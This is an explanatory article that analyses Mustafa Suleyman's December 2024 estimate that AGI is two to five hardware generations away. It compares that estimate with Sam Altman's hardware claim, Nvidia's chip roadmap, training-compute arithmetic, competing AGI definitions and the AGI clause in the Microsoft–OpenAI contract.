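# Mustafa Suleyman's December 2024 estimate that AGI is two to five hardware generations away

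## What Suleyman said, and what he was answering

In December 2024 Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft's consumer AI division, said publicly that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was plausible within the next two to five hardware generations, which he reckoned could take up to ten years. AGI commonly means AI with broad human-level ability, though definitions differ. Suleyman did not think anyone could build it on the GB200, the data-centre product that Nvidia was then bringing to market. He was replying to Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who had written a few weeks earlier that current hardware was enough.

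### Microsoft's position in 2024

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and then spent several years as a Google vice president. In 2022 he left to found a start-up, Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi. In 2024 Microsoft licensed Inflection's technology and hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the staff. His new division, Microsoft AI, ran the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine, the Edge browser and the MSN website.

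Microsoft relied on OpenAI for its most capable models. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* that when Suleyman arrived in March 2024, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. Suleyman described the arrangement to Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, on the episode of Patel's podcast Decoder in which he gave the AGI estimate. In the edited transcript, Patel's *Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser*, Suleyman explained that Microsoft received models and intellectual property while OpenAI received computing power and funding. His own team was training models on the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's main models at the time, and would not try to match OpenAI's next, larger ones.

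AGI also mattered commercially to both companies. Patel raised press reports that OpenAI could walk away from the Microsoft deal once it declared AGI, and said this gave Altman "a lot of incentives" to call it close. By the same reasoning, Microsoft had cause to prefer a later date, since it stood to lose its main supplier of models. Patel asked whether Suleyman had a backup plan. Suleyman said no, added that the definition of AGI was very unclear, and promised that his team would be able to train the best models in the world "whatever happens". Both he and Altman had a commercial interest in when AGI arrived, though nothing in the conversation suggests that the contract shaped Suleyman's estimate.

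### Altman's answer on Reddit

Altman made his claim in a question session on Reddit. The session took place on 31 October 2024, according to *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), a thread on OpenAI's user forum. A user asked, "Is AGI achievable with known hardware or will it take something entirely different?" Altman replied, "we believe it is achievable with current hardware". The original wording is preserved in *redditで開催されたOpenAIのAMAの回答まとめ*, where a Japanese blogger, Martin, collected about 60 answers from the session.

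Altman did not define "current hardware" or AGI in his answer, and he gave no date. The user had contrasted known hardware with something entirely different, so Altman may have meant only that AGI needs no new kind of machine. If so, the successors of the GB200 would also count as current hardware, and Suleyman would have had little to dispute. But Altman wrote "current" where the user had written "known", which suggests he meant chips that already existed.

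Critics noticed at once that Altman had not said what hardware he meant. Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is "Achievable With Current Hardware"*, called the claim "fairly empty" without that information. He compared it to Elon Musk's old promise that Tesla's cars at the time already had the hardware to drive themselves, which Tesla had since quietly dropped from its website. The comparison is fair in at least one respect, because it is hard to show that hardware is too weak while the software is unfinished. Other outlets exaggerated the claim. In the headline of *ChatGPT-5 won't be coming in 2025, according to Sam Altman*, TechRadar claimed that "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability, was achievable on today's hardware, although the reply it quoted was about AGI.

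Another user then asked whether known neural network designs would be enough, or whether AGI needed a fundamental scientific breakthrough. Mark Chen, OpenAI's senior vice president of research, asked in reply whether it would count if an existing language model proposed the breakthrough. OpenAI's position, then, was that the chips were good enough, but it remained an open question whether anyone yet knew what to run on them.

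### The exchange on Decoder

Patel began the interview with Altman's claim and asked Suleyman whether he thought it was possible. Suleyman asked what "current hardware" meant, and Patel answered, "Within one or two generations of what we have now, I would say."

That definition was Patel's, though it is easy to attribute it to Suleyman. The podcast site Metacast hosts the audio of The Verge's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser* (2024) with a machine-made transcript that has no speaker names, so the phrase runs straight into Suleyman's answer. The Verge's edited transcript separates the turns, and Suleyman's question plainly calls for a reply from Patel. The Verge's news story, *Microsoft's AI boss and Sam Altman disagree on what it takes to get to AGI*, attributes the definition to Patel by name. Asia Business Daily's *'OpenAI Investment' MS's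 Suleyman AI CEO* distorts the phrase, reporting that Suleyman had called the GB200 itself a first- or second-generation product.

With the definition settled, Suleyman said he did not think AGI could be achieved on GB200s, but that it would be "plausible at some point in the next two to five generations". He did not want to call it "a high probability that it's two years away", but he thought "within the next five to seven years", since a hardware generation now took 18 to 24 months. Five generations could therefore mean up to ten years, "depending on how things go". He added that the chips posed increasingly hard problems, and that he expected progress, and the return on each dollar, to be less steady than before. He then said, "But things are accelerating very fast. So, I agree with that sentiment."

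Patel summarized this as between two and ten years. In Patel's edited transcript, Suleyman answers that the uncertainty was so high that "any categorical declarations" felt "sort of ungrounded to me and over the top". In the machine transcript of The Verge's audio, he first says "I think that's the right" and breaks off. If that transcript is accurate here (it also contains the apparent error "GV200s"), Suleyman began to accept the range and then stopped himself. Patel treated "between two and 10 years" as common ground for the rest of the conversation, and Suleyman didn't object. But the range was Patel's, and its lower end came from the two-year date that Suleyman had just declined to call highly probable.

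Suleyman was firmest in saying that the GB200 would fall short, but he supported that claim less than the rest of his answer and never explained it. He did not say how much computation AGI would need or name an ability that a system trained on GB200s would lack. His remarks about the difficulty of making better chips give a reason to expect later generations to arrive slowly, but they do not show that the present one is inadequate.

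### How far the two men disagreed

Patel's definition narrows the dispute considerably. If "current hardware" includes anything up to two generations ahead, then Altman's claim, as Patel put it to Suleyman, allows AGI to arrive on chips two generations on, which is where Suleyman's own range starts. Provided both counts begin from the GB200, the two estimates overlap at that point, so it was natural for Suleyman to say "I agree with that sentiment." The two men still differ on whether the GB200 or its immediate successor could be enough, and on how long a delay to allow for. However, Altman never adopted Patel's definition. If he meant the machines that OpenAI was already using or had on order, he and Suleyman disagreed directly.

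Most readers learned of the exchange from news stories, which made the disagreement sound sharper. The Verge put "disagree" in its headline on 9 December 2024, the day it released the episode, and reported that AGI could take as long as ten years. The story included Patel's definition and the warning against categorical declarations, but its long quotation from Suleyman's answer stops just before the remarks about chips and the closing words of agreement.

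The next day, Business Insider published *Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman says Sam Altman's AGI timeline is plausible — but not probable* (2024). Altman's Reddit answer had contained no timeline. Suleyman had applied "plausible" to his own range of two to five generations and had never used the words "not probable". He had declined to assert a high probability for a date two years away, which is compatible with thinking the chance is one in three.

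Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO predicts AGI within 7 years* went wrong in the other direction. It reported that AGI "will be achieved within 5 to 7 years" and left out Patel's definition. It also dropped the words "I don't want to say" from its quotation, leaving "I think it's a high probability that it's two years away", the reverse of what Suleyman had said.

Suleyman's wording is partly to blame. "Plausible" means that an outcome deserves to be taken seriously, but it doesn't give a probability. His sentence about five to seven years is ambiguous. It comes straight after he declined to call two years highly probable, so it could mean that five to seven years *is* highly probable, which is how Windows Central seems to have read it. It could equally be a loose central guess, and this is the safer reading because he went on to mention ten years and warn about uncertainty. He came closest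 to stating a likelihood when he described something short of AGI. He thought that within five to ten years, AI systems "could likely" perform most human knowledge work, meaning work done mainly with information, such as law or programming.

Suleyman gave the interview before Altman spoke at the New York Times DealBook Summit, so he was answering only the Reddit remark. At the end of the episode, Patel mentions that they spoke "over the Thanksgiving break", which in 2024 fell in the last days of November. Altman's summit appearance, where he seemed to lower the bar for AGI, came the following week. Patel refers to it only in the introduction, which he evidently recorded afterwards. Asia Business Daily nevertheless presented the interview as conflicting with what Altman had said at the summit five days before. Patel's introduction also exists in two versions. In the written one, Suleyman is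 optimistic "but on a much longer timeframe", while in the audio, according to The Verge, Patel calls it "a much more diffuse time frame than Sam Altman", which is closer to what Suleyman said.

### Creativity and scale

Suleyman defended the technology of the day, though the headlines alone might suggest he was sceptical of it. Patel said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, did not come up with original ideas as a very good human professional does, and asked whether they led directly to AGI or whether a different kind of system was needed. Suleyman replied that people used to expect these models only to repeat their training data, and had been wrong. A model answers a new question by finding a point between the many examples it has learned from, and he regarded this as "the beginning of creativity".

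The argument does not justify his confidence: an answer can be worded in a way nobody has written before and still contain no idea worth having. Suleyman seems to have felt this difficulty, because he granted Patel's point about initiative. He called it "kind of an open question" whether models could be creative unprompted or with only light guidance, though he felt "very optimistic" about it. He saw much of the remaining work as engineering: giving a model a lasting memory, and having a second or third system monitor and correct it as it worked. Early "chain of thought" methods, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, encouraged him to think that models could string actions together over longer tasks. He thought the job was not "done and dusted" but was on the right path.

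Patel later asked about a worry then common in the industry, that each new model was improving on the last by less than people had hoped. Suleyman saw no sign of "a structural slowdown" and expected the next models to bring the same "seismic gains" as earlier ones. He thought developers could still extract large gains from existing models, and that more would come from "the next two orders of magnitude of training", or a hundred times as much computation. He also didn't expect training data to run short soon. He said models could learn more from the same data with more computation, and developers could add records of how people used the products, text written by other models, and conversations between AI systems.

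These views help explain why he answered a question about AGI in hardware generations. He told Patel that size was "by far the overriding predictor" of what a model could do, and that his team compared models only within a "weight class", a band of similar training computation. Suleyman thought that by the time one training run reached 10^27 FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), only three or four laboratories in the world would have the resources for it, because each tenfold increase required a "phenomenal piece of physical infrastructure" drawing hundreds of megawatts of power and soon gigawatts. If ability follows computation this closely, the pace of AI depends heavily on how fast the machines improve and how fast companies can install them. He expected the gap between one model and the next to grow from 12–18 months to 18–24 months, "and then a bit longer", because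 the new models were more expensive and more fragile to train. He had also given 18–24 months as the length of a chip generation.

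## What counts as a hardware generation

Suleyman estimated the distance to AGI in hardware generations. He said a generation took 18 to 24 months but never defined the term, which has no settled meaning. Nvidia releases a new AI product every year and a new chip architecture (basic design) about every two years. If each product counts as a generation, the second generation after the GB200 reached customers in autumn 2026, but if only new architectures count, it will not arrive before 2028.

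### The GB200 and what a new generation changes

The name GB200 can refer to a "superchip" or to a whole rack of them. The superchip joins a Grace central processor to two Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in AI. The rack, called the GB200 NVL72, is liquid-cooled and holds 36 superchips. Its 72 GPUs exchange data over fast links called NVLink, and Nvidia says the rack acts as "a single, massive GPU". Each GPU in the rack has about 186 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for a large model, so developers spread the model over many GPUs. Slow links would leave those GPUs idle while they waited for one another.

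A new generation may bring faster chips, more memory, quicker links or cheaper computation, but it rarely improves all of these equally. A chip works faster on numbers with fewer binary digits (bits). For the superchip, Nvidia gives a top speed of 10 petaflops (10^16 operations a second) with 16-bit numbers, 20 with 8-bit numbers and 40 with 4-bit numbers. Developers have mostly trained models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and used the less precise 4-bit format, FP4, to run finished models. A large gain in FP4 speed may therefore do little to speed up training.

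How much a new hardware generation improves performance depends on the task. Nvidia projected that its GB200 racks would run a very large language model 30 times as fast as the H100, its main AI chip of the previous generation, under a tight limit on response time, but train one only 4 times as fast. For the training figure, it compared two clusters of about 32,800 GPUs each. So a company trying to build AGI would gain a factor of 4 from the new generation, while one that had already built AGI and wanted to offer it to the public would gain far more.

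### From generations to years

Two generations, the low end of Suleyman's estimate, take three to four years at 18 to 24 months each. Counted from December 2024, when The Verge released the interview, they would end between late 2027 and late 2028. Five generations, the high end, take seven and a half to ten years and would end between mid-2032 and late 2034.

His other figure, "within the next five to seven years", means late 2029 to late 2031. At his own rate, that is between two and a half and just under five generations, which covers only the middle of his two-to-five range. He offered the figure as if it followed from the length of a generation, but it also requires an assumption about which generation is most likely to bring AGI.

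Patel's lower limit of two years fits even less well, since two generations in two years would mean one a year. Nvidia does release products at that rate, so the limit makes sense if each product counts as a generation, but then five generations would take five years, not ten. Patel's "between two and 10 years" combines the lower limit from counting products with the upper limit from counting one generation every two years.

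The starting point is uncertain too, but the GB200 is a more natural choice than the H100 because Suleyman ruled out the GB200 by name and then spoke of the "next" generations. When Patel spoke of "what we have now", the GB200 was only reaching its first customers, and most working AI clusters used older chips such as the H100. Counting from the H100 would make Blackwell, the GB200's generation, the first and move every later date one generation earlier.

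### Counting along Nvidia's roadmap

In March 2026 Nvidia updated its roadmap through 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026), the company plans to follow Vera Rubin, its 2026 product, with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. The table shows both counts. The changes to each chip are taken from The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, and the Blackwell memory figures are from Nvidia's specifications.

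| Product | Year | Steps after GB200, by product | Steps after GB200, by architecture | FP4 speed per GPU | Memory per GPU | GPUs per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2024–25 | 0 | 0 | 10 petaflops | 186 GB | 72 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 1 | 0 | 15 petaflops | 278 GB | 72 |
| Vera Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 1 | 50 petaflops | 288 GB | 72 |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 (planned) | 3 | 1 | 100 petaflops (planned) | 1 TB (planned) | 144 (planned) |
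| Feynman | 2028 (planned) | 4 | 2 | not announced | probably over 1 TB | 144 (planned) |

The GB300 is the weakest case for counting each product as a generation. It has 50% more memory than the GB200 and is 50% faster in FP4, but SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives both the same speed in the 16-bit and 8-bit formats, and Nvidia lists identical rack totals for those formats. A developer whose training run was limited by arithmetic speed would gain almost nothing from switching. If AGI is impossible on a GB200 for lack of training computation, it should be impossible on a GB300 for the same reason.

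Vera Rubin is a larger step. Its GPU is five times as fast as the GB200's in FP4, and its NVLink connections carry twice as much data. On 31 May 2026 Nvidia announced that production was reaching full scale and shipments would start in the autumn. By 17 November the Vera Rubin rack had shipped, according to Nvidia. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists working racks at five cloud companies, including Microsoft and Google. The new architecture reached customers about two years after the interview, at the slow end of Suleyman's 18 to 24 months.

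That timing suggests he was counting architectures. If the pace holds, the second architecture, Feynman, will arrive in 2028 and the fifth around 2034, which fits his "up to 10 years". If he was counting products, the second generation was Vera Rubin, and the fifth would be Feynman's successor, around 2029. The Next Platform expects that to be a "Feynman Ultra", which Nvidia has not announced.

The later dates are less certain than a roadmap makes them look. In July 2026, James (2026) relayed a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Kyber, the new rack meant to link 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, had been delayed to 2028 (*Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). SemiAnalysis attributed the delay to difficulty manufacturing the large circuit board that carries signals between parts of the rack. It also said that customers had rejected a substitute made of two existing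 racks placed back to back.

Another report that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, mentions a claim that Nvidia had dropped the planned Rubin Ultra, with four pieces of silicon in one package, for a version with two pieces and half the performance. By the table's figures, that version would be no faster than the ordinary Rubin, and the third step in the product count would be about as small as the one from GB200 to GB300.

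Nvidia answered that its roadmap was "intact", but Tom's Hardware pointed out that this leaves open whether each product will arrive in its original year. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* (Tu, 2026) cites suppliers in Taiwan who thought the rack's troubles were unlikely to change the plan for the chips. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, again said the roadmap was on track. Neither report addresses Feynman directly. But a chip without its rack is only part of a generation, since one of the main benefits of a new rack is that more GPUs can work as one.

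### Whether GB200s could be enough

If Suleyman's verdict on the GB200 was about training, one objection is that a company with slower chips can buy more of them or train for longer. The total computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer uses, and the length of the run.

Consider a run on 100,000 GB200 GPUs, which would fill about 1,400 racks. Nvidia's 10 petaflops for 16-bit numbers is the speed of a superchip with two GPUs, so each GPU accounts for 5. The figure also assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that the developer has set to zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training doesn't use this, and without it the speed halves again, to 2.5 petaflops. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* lists the same figure, 2,500 teraflops, for ordinary "dense" work. If the developer keeps the chips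 busy at 40% of that speed for 100 days, the sum is:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP

This run comes within 14% of the 10^27 FLOP that Suleyman named in the interview, and 16 more days would close the gap. With 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed and the same utilisation, the cluster would get there in 58 days. (In the edited transcript that Patel published, a note in brackets explains the figure as operations per second. It has to be a total, since 10^27 operations a second would take some 400 billion of these GPUs.)

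So the GB200 put the largest training run that Suleyman mentioned within reach, and his claim holds only if AGI requires much more compute than that. If it takes 10^28 FLOP, the same cluster would need more than three years, and its owner would have newer chips by then. A million GPUs could finish in under four months if the developer could still keep them busy 40% of the time. That is harder in a bigger cluster, because more parts can fail and more data has to move between them.

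Money, power and networking set the practical limit, and newer hardware helps with all three. SemiAnalysis puts the power draw of one GB300 GPU at 1,400 watts, so 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts and a million need 1.4 gigawatts, not counting the central processors, network or cooling. Along with Vera Rubin, Nvidia introduced network switches that use light in place of some electrical connections, and it presents them as the basis for sites with a million GPUs. A better chip gets more computation out of a given building and power supply, and a better network lets more chips work together. Either improvement may lower the cost of a calculation that was already possible, but far too expensive, enough for a board to approve it.

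Suleyman's claim is stronger if he was thinking of running AGI as well as training it. A system that needs a whole rack to answer one person might be a scientific success, but it would not do most of the world's knowledge work. Running a model strains memory and the links between chips more than training does, and these are the areas where successive hardware generations have improved most. Suleyman didn't draw this distinction, though, and spending more on machines is a remedy here too.

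### Chips outside Nvidia's count

Nvidia's roadmap is a reasonable way to measure hardware generations for most of the industry. The Next Platform estimates that machines built on Nvidia technology made up between 61% and 77% of server spending in 2025. But several of the leading AI developers do not depend on Nvidia alone.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on GB200 NVL72 systems, the machine that Suleyman named. His own division, Microsoft AI, said in August 2025 that it had trained MAI-1-preview, a language model it built in-house, on about 15,000 H100s, which are one generation older. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, and Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs.

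The count of Nvidia generations means little for Google. Tom's Hardware reports that Google's TPU 8t can join up to 9,600 chip packages in one fast network, against 72 GPUs in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. Nvidia hopes to link 1,152 with Feynman in 2028. These figures show that a rival can lead Nvidia in one of the things that define a generation while trailing in another, but they don't measure total power, because the chips differ in speed and the links in quality. If a laboratory built AGI on TPUs in 2027, it would be hard to say how many generations had passed, and Suleyman's estimate includes no rule for deciding.

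### How far better algorithms replace hardware

A deeper objection to counting hardware is that developers need less of it over time to reach the same performance, because researchers find better neural network designs, better training data and better ways to use that data. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024, from language models of the previous decade, that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

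At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of almost five in 18 months and eight in 24. Better algorithms would then contribute about as much in one of Suleyman's generations as the fivefold FP4 gain from Blackwell to Rubin, with no new chips. The run of 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the example above, if carried out two years after the interview, would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^27 FLOP at late-2024 efficiency. This weakens the claim about GB200s more than the dates. Suleyman could be right that AGI is four to ten years away even if Altman is right about the hardware, because researchers might need that long to learn how to build AGI and then be able to do so on old machines.

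Software progress depends partly on hardware, however. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson of Forethought discuss whether AI could quickly make itself much more capable through better algorithms alone, with no new chips. One obstacle they consider is that some of the most important advances help much only at large scale. Their examples are the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the "mixture of experts", in which only part of a model works on each input. Neither looks like much of an improvement on a small machine. If many advances are like this, researchers need big computers to find and benefit from them, and part of the gain that Epoch AI attributed to algorithms was available only because the hardware had grown. Tillman and Davidson add that the data needed to settle such questions is held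 inside AI companies.

### Suleyman's views on cost and growth

Two years later, it is hard to check whether Suleyman was right to doubt that performance per dollar would keep improving as steadily as before. Blackwood notes that Nvidia disclosed neither the number of Vera Rubin systems it had shipped nor their average price, and outsiders cannot calculate the cost of a given amount of computation without a price. The limited evidence slightly supports his doubt. Blackwood identifies the cost of memory and the complexity of whole-rack systems as new concerns for buyers, and Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the financial year that begins in early 2027.

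By then Suleyman was writing about computation in a very different tone. In *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time*, an April 2026 essay for MIT Technology Review, Suleyman (2026) argued that human intuition expects steady, linear change and so fails with exponential growth. He wrote that training had grown a trillionfold since he began work on AI in 2010, from about 10^14 FLOP to over 10^26. (He called this growth in "training data", but FLOP measure computation.) He thought the explosion was "still only just beginning" and saw no wall ahead.

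The essay contradicts his earlier doubt less than it first seems to. A trillionfold rise in computation over 16 years averages between five and six times a year. Better chips account for much less than that. Even the fivefold gain in FP4 performance from Blackwell to Rubin, spread over two years, is about 2.2 times a year. Most of the rest must come from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. Total computation can keep growing very fast while each dollar buys only a little more of it, as long as investors are willing to pay. But that growth would depend on budgets and power stations at least as much as on the next generation of chips, which makes the hardware generation a poor unit for forecasting AGI.

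## What Suleyman and OpenAI each mean by AGI

Suleyman gave Patel his timeline before defining AGI. He then defined it to include physical work as well as office work, which made his definition broader than OpenAI's. By June 2026 he was using a definition that was easier to meet, so whether AGI arrives within his two to five hardware generations depends partly on which of his definitions one uses.

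### Suleyman's definition in 2024

Patel suggested that AGI would take the world "through the singularity" and asked how anyone who expected that could still care about launching the Copilot app on the iPhone. Suleyman answered that it depended on the definition. He distinguished AGI from the singularity, which he described as a system that keeps improving itself, faster and faster, until it is far beyond human intelligence. By AGI, according to Patel's published transcript, Suleyman meant a general-purpose "learning system" able to "perform well" in "all" the training environments that people can handle.

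"Learning system" implies that the system must be able to acquire new skills, however many it already has. "All" is the most demanding word, because failing at a single kind of human activity would disqualify the system. "Perform well" is vague, since Suleyman didn't say whether he meant as well as an average worker or an expert. In machine learning, a training environment is a setting where a system tries things and gets feedback. Suleyman seems to have meant any setting where people learn to do things, because his examples a few minutes later were making a table and playing baseball with a friend.

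He also said explicitly that his definition of AGI covers physical work, although the edited transcript obscures this. It reads "So, knowledge work, by the way, that includes physical labor", which makes physical labour sound like a kind of knowledge work. In the machine transcript of The Verge's audio, "knowledge work" ends one sentence, and in the next he says that "the definition" includes physical labour.

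Suleyman then described a lesser system that he could "well imagine". It would learn to perform well in "a very wide range of environments" without much handcrafted prompting, meaning detailed instructions that people write in advance. He expected this system to take on most knowledge work, but said it was "not necessarily going to be AGI". He didn't say what it would lack. His description of AGI differs mainly in covering "all" environments rather than "a very wide range". Physical work is the most likely candidate for what's missing, since he had just brought up robotics.

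The dates are harder to reconcile. Any system that met Suleyman's definition of AGI could also do most knowledge work, so AGI cannot come first. Yet he had suggested five to seven years for AGI and now gave five to ten for automating knowledge work, which is easier. He may have been less confident about AGI, since he called it "plausible" and the automation of knowledge work likely. A modest chance of AGI within seven years is compatible with a good chance of automated knowledge work within ten. Or he may have had a looser definition of AGI in mind when he answered the question about hardware, and switched to a stricter one after Patel mentioned the singularity.

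Robotics raises a problem for Suleyman's estimate, which he stated in generations of data-centre chips. He said that "a lot of my skepticism" came from the slow progress and complexity of getting things done in robotics, which is the nearest he came to explaining why the GB200 would fall short. But a robot that cannot fold laundry may have clumsy hands, a weak battery or too few recorded examples to learn from, and a faster data-centre chip fixes none of these directly. It can help indirectly, because developers can train robots in simulation, which takes a lot of computation. Still, if robotics was the main obstacle, the GB200 might be powerful enough for everything AGI has to do at a desk, and Suleyman could be right about the date for reasons that have little to do with the chip.

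### OpenAI's definitions

OpenAI's best-known definition, from its 2018 charter, is narrower than Suleyman's. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform" is stricter than Suleyman's "perform well", but "most" is looser than his "all", and the system doesn't have to be a good learner as long as it can do the work. Physical jobs count if they have economic value, but a system could fail at all of them and still qualify if office work made up more than half of the total. The charter doesn't specify how to measure that total, such as by hours, wages or kinds of job.

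In July 2024 OpenAI's executives showed employees a different scale. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, it had five levels:

1. Chatbots, which converse in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents, which can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
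4. Innovators, which can come up with new inventions.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization.

The executives placed OpenAI at the first level, close to the second, but did not say which level was AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that the term did not appear on the list and asked whether AGI meant level 4, level 5 or a future level 6. Bloomberg described the levels as steps toward AGI, while Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) called them levels of AGI, which would make an ordinary chatbot the lowest level of AGI.

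Altman then seemed to lower his standard for AGI. At the New York Times DealBook Summit on 4 December 2024, he guessed that AGI would arrive earlier than most people expected and would "matter much less" than they thought. He said the world would go on in mostly the same way and that a long time would pass between AGI and superintelligence. Heath concluded in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* that OpenAI's leaders now used "superintelligence" for what they had once called AGI. The Verge, Heath's publication, had also heard that OpenAI meant to combine its language models and declare the result AGI.

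Altman's remarks alone don't prove that he had changed the definition. He attributed the delay to "inertia in society", and said that perhaps little would change in the first couple of years and perhaps a lot after that. A system could outperform people at most paid work, as the charter requires, and employers could still take years to reorganize around it. The plan The Verge had heard about is better evidence of a lower standard, since a bundle of 2024's language models would not have met the charter's definition.

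In his introduction to the episode, Patel said that Altman seemed to have lowered the bar for AGI "entirely", and that Suleyman's retreat from the idea of AGI as a superintelligence felt like "another kind of redefinition". The criticism is less fair to Suleyman, because OpenAI's charter had never required AGI to be a superintelligence either, and Suleyman set a higher bar than the charter did by insisting on physical work. But both men made AGI sound less momentous than Patel's picture of a world "through the singularity".

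### What the word was worth

According to OpenAI's published account of its structure, which Goldman quoted, the board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology from before that point. This was the way out of the Microsoft deal that Patel had raised with Suleyman.

Microsoft and OpenAI initially used the charter's definition of AGI as the test in their contract. The Verge reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* that their 36-page agreement of 2019 repeated that definition almost word for word. The agreement became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The definition left much open to dispute, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) remarks in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract depending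 on AGI needs "something a little more concrete".

The companies apparently agreed, because in 2023 they adopted a financial test. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate a total of about $100 billion in profits, the maximum due to its earliest investors. The systems did not need to have earned that money yet. The test makes more sense as protection for investors than as a description of intelligence, since it kept OpenAI from cutting Microsoft off before its technology could earn enough to pay what the company owed.

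The profit test also weakens the suspicion that Altman was lowering the definition of AGI to escape the deal. If The Information's report is accurate, describing AGI more modestly in public could not have released OpenAI, which would still have had to show that its systems could earn $100 billion. OpenAI also had a reason to give up the clause. According to the headline of a Financial Times story linked in The Verge's notes for the December 2024 episode, OpenAI was seeking to "unlock investment" by dropping it. A looser public meaning of AGI might still have helped OpenAI in negotiations, but that is a weaker motive than the one Patel described.

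In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that the two companies had limited the effect of a declaration of AGI. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and, if it came before 2030, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. In return, Microsoft could now pursue AGI on its own. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it would have to stay under a limit on computing power, which was well above what the leading models of the time had needed.

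The announcement didn't include the definition the panel would apply. The following February, the *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed only that the contractual definition and the procedure were unchanged.

Two months later, the companies seem to have dropped the AGI clause. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) set out on 27 April in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts that share at 20 percent. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, though neither company said so explicitly. On 26 April, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission in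 *Our principles* as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define AGI.

In December 2024, Suleyman's bar for AGI was high and Altman's seemed low, and each suited the man's own company. That doesn't show that either man chose his words because of the contract, and Suleyman had played down AGI before he joined Microsoft, which is some evidence that he didn't.

### How Suleyman's terms changed

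In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman proposed the term "artificial capable intelligence" for a stage between the chatbots of 2023 and AGI, in which AI could pursue complicated goals with little supervision. As a test, he suggested giving a system $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million by selling goods online within a few months. The system he described to Patel in 2024, which could do most knowledge work but would not necessarily be AGI, closely resembles this idea. He told Patel that AGI had become "so dramatized" that people lost sight of what particular systems could do, and that he would rather build useful companions than pursue "the theoretical super intelligence quest".

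In November 2025, soon after the revised contract freed Microsoft to do this work, Suleyman announced that the superintelligence team he led would build "humanist superintelligence", which he defined as incredibly advanced AI that always works in the service of people. This definition describes the technology's purpose but not the level of ability that would count as superintelligence. Goldman and Kahn judged the industry's turn to the term to be, for now, "better marketing than science". Suleyman still rejected talk of a race to AGI, and he told Axios (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025) that the team would need "a good year or two" before it was producing frontier models.

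Patel pressed him for exact definitions in June 2026, at the end of the interview published as Decoder's *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*. Suleyman gave three:

- AGI is the point at which AI can do most human tasks and is "as good as most people at most things". He called it "the first rung on the ladder".
- Superintelligence dramatically exceeds human performance on many tasks and discovers new knowledge by itself, as a scientist does.
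- The singularity lies far beyond that, when a superintelligence improves itself at an ever faster rate. He found the idea "a little bit too wacky for my taste".

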